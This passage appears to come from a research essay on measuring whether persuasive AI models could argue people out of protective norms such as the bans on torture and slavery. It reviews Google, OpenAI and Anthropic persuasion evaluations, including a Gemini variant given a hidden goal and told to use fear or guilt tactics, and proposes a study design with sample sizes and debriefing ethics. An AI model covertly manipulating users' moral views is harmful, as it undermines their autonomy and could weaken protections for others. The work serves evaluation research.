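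The two arguments have the same form, so we can't use their form to decide which to resist. We can't use the strength of the intuition either, because people held the cruel norm as confidently as they hold the protective one. If no argument could change anyone's mind, an AI couldn't persuade people to accept torture, but they would also have kept the ban on interracial marriage. A society could therefore score high on resistance to persuasion whether its norms were decent or cruel.

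Another test is whether a change takes protection away from someone. This distinguishes accepting interracial marriage, which exposes nobody to harm, from permitting torture, which exposes every suspect. The test works less well when people disagree about who needs protecting. Opponents of kidney sales think the ban protects poor people from exploitation, while supporters of sales think it leaves patients to die. Abolishing slavery also took away legal rights that slaveholders considered theirs, so we need a moral view about which protections count before the test gives the right answer.

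Sharma and colleagues take another approach and look at how someone was persuaded. In one of their examples, an AI puts unconscious pressure on someone to rank economic needs above protecting a forest, or the reverse, and they count both as disempowering. This avoids letting an AI company decide which values are good, but it can't establish whether a conclusion is right. A slaveholder who gave up slavery only because a chatbot pressured him would count as disempowered, although the people he freed would be far better off. One who sincerely reaffirmed slavery after careful reflection might not count as disempowered.

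Shielding people from argument has its own risk. People who are certain of their values can tell an AI assistant to block every message that might change their minds, but people who think they may be wrong can't do this without giving up the chance to learn. If everyone has powerful persuasive AI and powerful filters, people who are certain will find it easier to keep their views, good or bad, and thoughtful people will be more exposed to persuasion.

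So it is better for people to be selective about which arguments persuade them than to resist them all. Tennant and colleagues apply a similar standard to models, whose advice should change in response to morally relevant information and nothing else. Likewise, a good argument should affect people more than a bad one. But people who disagree about a norm often disagree about which arguments are good. Some comparisons avoid that dispute. For example, an argument for torture that rests on an invented success rate is worse than the same argument with the true figure, whatever one thinks about torture.

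## How to measure the risk

AI companies already test whether their models can persuade or manipulate people, and European rules cover manipulation. But the published tests deal with politics, money and health, so they can't show whether a model could argue people out of a protective norm such as the ban on torture. Researchers could test this, but they would need many participants and would have to make some difficult ethical decisions.

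### What companies and regulators test now

Google has the most explicit threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced it in September, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now defines it as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", to a degree that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google calls this threshold exploratory, and the definition doesn't quantify "substantially".

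If a model comes close enough to the threshold to set off an alert, Google's staff assess the risk and plan a response. A model that crosses the threshold needs a safety case, a structured argument that its risks are acceptable, before Google releases it to the public. Google can keep developing it and using it internally in the meantime.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the human studies behind this work. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and, in one version, instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. The rest read cards that also argued for one side.

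On policy, the chatbot changed more opinions than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but it had no significant effect on donations. The version instructed to be manipulative used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version, but was no more successful. Researchers therefore can't judge how much a model influences people by counting its manipulative tactics.

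The policy topics included Indian farm subsidies, work requirements for American health insurance and British taxes on private schools. The topic closest to a protective norm was live facial recognition by the police, because it affects privacy and the freedom to protest. Akbulut and colleagues also do not describe any follow-up after the day of the experiment.

OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. It was originally one of four on the company's list, alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it in April 2025, although recent models had reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The company now relies on rules for its models' behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

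To stay on the list, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The slow weakening of a norm is not instantaneous, and nobody can say in advance whether it could be remedied. These criteria could therefore exclude it even if the eventual harm were enormous.

Fortune (2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the decision a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. An unnamed safety researcher thought it reasonable, partly because manipulation is hard to test before release.

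OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian rules, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but defines it mainly in terms of influence operations and elections. The framework sets out three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which OpenAI prefers to monitor after release. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned accounts promoting a fake think tank. Such monitoring can catch propagandists, but it wouldn't reveal whether ordinary users had become more tolerant of torture after asking ChatGPT about it.

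*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. A model's hacking ability, not its persuasiveness, prompted the change. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version of the framework.

In a persuasion test Anthropic published in 2024, people rated a claim, such as that college athletes should not receive salaries, then read an argument by a human or an AI and rated the claim again (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*). This method is better than OpenAI's assessment of its o1 model, which relied mainly on how persuasive raters thought a message was, because such ratings rarely match a message's real effect. But Chen and colleagues found flaws in Anthropic's test. For example,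 people who read the human arguments were much more likely to have taken part more than once.

The EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers harmful manipulation. According to Akbulut and colleagues, both documents define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A weakened norm might eventually count as such an outcome, but someone would first have to measure it.

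### A test for protective norms

Researchers could start with a fixed panel of norms, from contested to nearly universal, such as the bans on kidney sales, torture, child labour, killing civilians and slavery. They would survey people to find out how many accept each norm and how many say no benefit could justify breaking it. The panel should also include an ordinary policy such as free trade. If a chatbot shifts views on free trade but not on slavery, people's opposition to slavery has probably withstood a capable persuader, but if it shifts neither, the chatbot may just be unpersuasive.

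About a week later, each participant would discuss one topic from the panel with the chatbot. A computer would randomly assign the chatbot to argue for or against the norm, regardless of the participant's earlier answers, so that researchers would not mistake regression to the mean for persuasion. People who already reject slavery completely can't show stronger opposition on a simple rating scale, so the questions need to leave room for change in both directions. Researchers could ask how much good an exception would have to do before the person accepted it, with "no amount" as one of the answers.

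The test needs two control groups. People in one would discuss the same topic with a chatbot that took no side, which would show how much answers change without an argument. People in the other would hear a human argue against the norm, which would show whether AI adds to an existing danger. Google's cards can't replace either group. They were unusually persuasive in the health experiments, which may partly explain why Gemini looked weak there.

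Everyone would then judge cases that the conversation had not mentioned. Someone who had discussed torturing a bomber might be asked about torturing a kidnapper, a political prisoner or a suspect's child. Everyone would answer the same questions again after three and nine months, along with new cases, so that they could not rely on remembered answers alone.

The test should also measure behavior. Participants could decide whether to give part of a bonus to a group that campaigns against torture, or whether to sign a real petition. Google let participants donate to invented charities, which are convenient but require deception. Whatever the task, it should require people to give something up, because in Google's policy experiments the chatbot affected signatures but not donations.

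Researchers would repeat all of this with each major new model, because results go out of date quickly. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were about as persuasive as human campaign videos. Later that year, the newer models they compared did better than a campaign ad. Researchers would also run an older model alongside each new one. Otherwise, a change in public opinion between two tests could look like a change in the models.

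The test should also include more than one country. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of Google's 24 comparisons.

If a model refuses to argue for slavery, its listeners would appear to hold firm even though they had heard no argument for it. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment with newer models, every chatbot agreed to argue its assigned side, but the topics were ordinary policies. The test should therefore cover both the public version of a model and a version that doesn't refuse, since people can remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded or stolen.

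### How many people the test needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, and count a result as significant if an effect at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time by chance. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. Because d is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people. The last column below assumes that 55% of participants still answer at the final follow-up, about the same share as in Sheen's kidney experiment after eighteen weeks.

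| Effect (d) | People needed per group | People to recruit per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 89 | 160 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 715 |
| 0.13 | 930 | 1,690 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 2,850 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 11,420 |

Sheen reports an effect of 0.42 on the day of the conversation and 0.13 eighteen weeks later. A study of the lasting effect would need more than ten times as many people as a study of the immediate one.

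Suppose the panel has six topics and each topic has four groups: AI for the norm, AI against it, a human against it, and no argument. To detect an effect of 0.13 on each topic at the last follow-up, researchers would have to recruit 24 × 1,690, or about 41,000 people. Hackenburg and colleagues had more, nearly 77,000, in their policy experiments. The human arguers would probably be the most expensive part, since they would need to hold about 10,000 conversations.

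Researchers need more people to show that one norm is firmer than another than to measure the effect on a single norm. The difference between two effects is less certain than either effect alone, so each group must be twice as large. To detect a difference of 0.13 between the effects on the bans on torture and slavery, researchers would need about 1,860 people per group at follow-up.

### Null results after several months

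A study with 89 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.42. If the effect fades to 0.13, the chance falls to about 14%, even if nobody drops out. Such a study would usually find a significant effect on the first day and none a few months later. That result would not show that people had returned to their old views, because the same pattern would appear if nearly a third of the effect had become permanent.

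Chen and colleagues' 2025 study of immigration was large enough to measure how much of a chatbot's effect lasted. Of the 5,198 participants, 3,412 answered again five weeks later. The effect had fallen from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval of about 0.14 to 0.27 at follow-up. We can therefore say with some confidence that more than a third of the effect lasted five weeks. We could not have established this with only a few hundred participants.

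To show that a norm has held, researchers should decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would worry them, then check whether the whole 95% interval lies below it. The formula above also gives the sample size this requires. If the true effect is zero and the smallest worrying effect is 0.10, a study needs 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling it out. With 89 per group, the interval would extend about 0.29 on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would not rule out a worrying effect.

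### The ethics of arguing against a good norm

A successful test could leave some participants with worse moral views. If an AI argued for torture with 1,570 people and one in a hundred became permanently more willing to accept it, that would be about 16 people. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, and they used low-stakes choices as an indicator of more serious risks. But results about a food supplement may not carry over to views on killing civilians, and even within their study, results in one of the three subject areas did not predict results in the others well.

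The usual remedy is debriefing, which means explaining afterwards what the experiment was about and correcting anything misleading. Google's participants watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz about it. A quiz can show that people understood the explanation, but not that their opinions returned to what they were before the experiment. People can keep a belief even after the evidence for it has been discredited, which psychologists call belief perseverance.

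Debriefing should work best against false claims. If the chatbot invented a figure for how often torture prevents attacks, the researchers can tell participants it was made up. But a participant who found a moral argument convincing may still find it convincing after learning that a chatbot made it as part of a study, so a good debriefing would need to include the best replies to that argument.

Follow-ups make the problem worse. If researchers debrief people straight away, they can't learn how long the argument's effect would have lasted on its own, but if they wait nine months, some people may act on their changed views in the meantime. A reasonable compromise would be to delay the debriefing only for contested topics such as kidney sales. For torture and slavery, researchers would debrief everyone immediately and use the follow-ups to measure any effect that remained.

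Researchers could also tell people from the start that an AI will argue for a position it may have been told to take. This would probably not ruin the test. The voters in Lin's study knew the AI would try to persuade them, and in Chen and colleagues' immigration study, whether the chatbot said it was a human or an AI made no detectable difference.

For the firmest norms, researchers would be safest starting with perhaps 50 volunteers, debriefing them, and measuring their views again a week later. They would expand the test only if those views had recovered. With 50 people they could detect only a large failure to recover, so they would have to keep checking as the numbers grew. They would also need to store the conversations securely, because a successful test would produce a collection of effective arguments for atrocities.

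### Simulated participants

Simulated participants, which are language models playing the part of people, would avoid most of these problems. They cost little and put nobody's morals at risk. Tennant and colleagues used them to study how models give moral advice, which made sense because they were studying the model giving the advice.

Using simulated participants to estimate how much real people would change their views is much harder to justify. Google's researchers ran both simulated and real conversations about public policy, and the chatbot used manipulative tactics more often in the simulated ones. They think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently from real ones. If so, the simulation distorted the chatbot's behavior, apart from any error in measuring whether the listener changed their mind.

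The result could also depend on which model simulates the public. Kim and Flanigan found that models differ widely in how easily they give way to social pressure. A company that used a model that rarely gives way would conclude that moral views are firm, even though a more pliable model would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

Before an experiment, researchers could still use simulations to find out which norms a model will argue against, discard confusing questions and choose the arguments most worth testing. They could also check a simulation against past experiments. If it correctly predicted how far people's views moved on kidney sales and free trade, and how much of the change remained later, it would deserve some trust on similar topics. Its predictions about slavery would still be guesses, because there are no human results to check them against.

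### Shifts that averages hide

If one participant in a hundred moves up five points on a seven-point scale and nobody else moves, the average rises by only 0.05 points. Most studies would not detect a change that small, but those few people might be the ones who would obey an order to torture someone.

The test should therefore also count how many people newly say they would take part in the act or help others do it. Google's studies come closer to this by counting people who cross the midpoint of the scale. Such counts need large groups too. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share willing to take part would require about 2,300 people in each group.

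If none of 930 people became willing, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. That would be 300,000 people if 100 million had the same conversation. No affordable experiment can rule out conversions this rare, so companies would also have to look for them among real users. They could, for example, watch for people who return repeatedly to arguments for violence, although this monitoring would reduce users' privacy.

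### Forced attention and real use

Participants in an experiment have already agreed to listen, but in ordinary life a persuader has to get someone's attention first. Google's participants had to exchange messages with the chatbot at least five times and could not leave the browser window.

In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one American voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with ordinary campaign methods. But ordinary methods could reach far more people, so the researchers concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat on this scale. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

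For protective norms, the average effect on a population is roughly the share of people who have the conversation multiplied by its effect on them. If 2% of users discuss torture with a chatbot that favours it, and each moves by 0.42 standard deviations, the average shift across all users is:

0.02 × 0.42 = 0.0084

An experiment on all users would need about 220,000 people per group to detect this. Measuring the two parts separately is more practical, with an experiment for the effect and anonymised usage records for the share. Either part can be misleading without the other, as Velez's experiment shows, because the covert argument seldom came up in it.

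The multiplication also assumes that the people who ask about torture are like everyone else. But they may be students writing essays, whose views hardly change, or guards looking for permission to use it, whose views matter a great deal. So usage records should show who asks and why, as far as privacy allows.

### Which result should trigger action

thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the "critical" level for persuasion in OpenAI's original framework as content strong enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. That bar is too high for protective norms, since a few converts in the wrong positions could do great damage. Google's term "substantially" could mean almost anything without a number attached.

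It would make more sense to have two levels of response. A model would trigger an alert if it moved people away from a nearly universal norm on the day of the conversation, and did so more than human arguers did. Stronger action would follow if the change lasted for months and either spread to cases the conversation hadn't covered or affected what people did. A rise in the number of people willing to take part in the act the norm forbids should count even if the average view of it hadn't changed.

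If a company tests ten norms at the 5% level and the model affects none of them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one result will be significant and trigger a false alert. After an alert, the company should therefore first repeat the test with new participants. If the model has no effect on a given norm, the chance that both tests of it will be significant is at most one in 400.

An inconclusive result should not count as a pass, because that would give companies a reason to run small studies. If the interval for slavery runs from zero to 0.3, the company has not shown that the model is safe and should test more people.

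The test could also show whether people respond to the quality of an argument. Researchers could randomly assign participants to read the same argument with either a true figure or an invented one that makes the case look much stronger. If the invented figure changed people's views more, the model could weaken the norm by lying, and that would call for action.

A company could respond by training the model to present the other side whenever it argues against a protective norm, refusing requests to tune it for persuasion, or delaying release until outsiders had repeated the test. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk criticizes the framework for still depending on Google's own judgment, with little external accountability. Outside checks would address that criticism.

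Google also allows itself to consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is just as manipulative and has weaker safeguards, Google may decide that releasing its own would add little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every company reasoned this way, they could all pass the threshold without any of them having to act.
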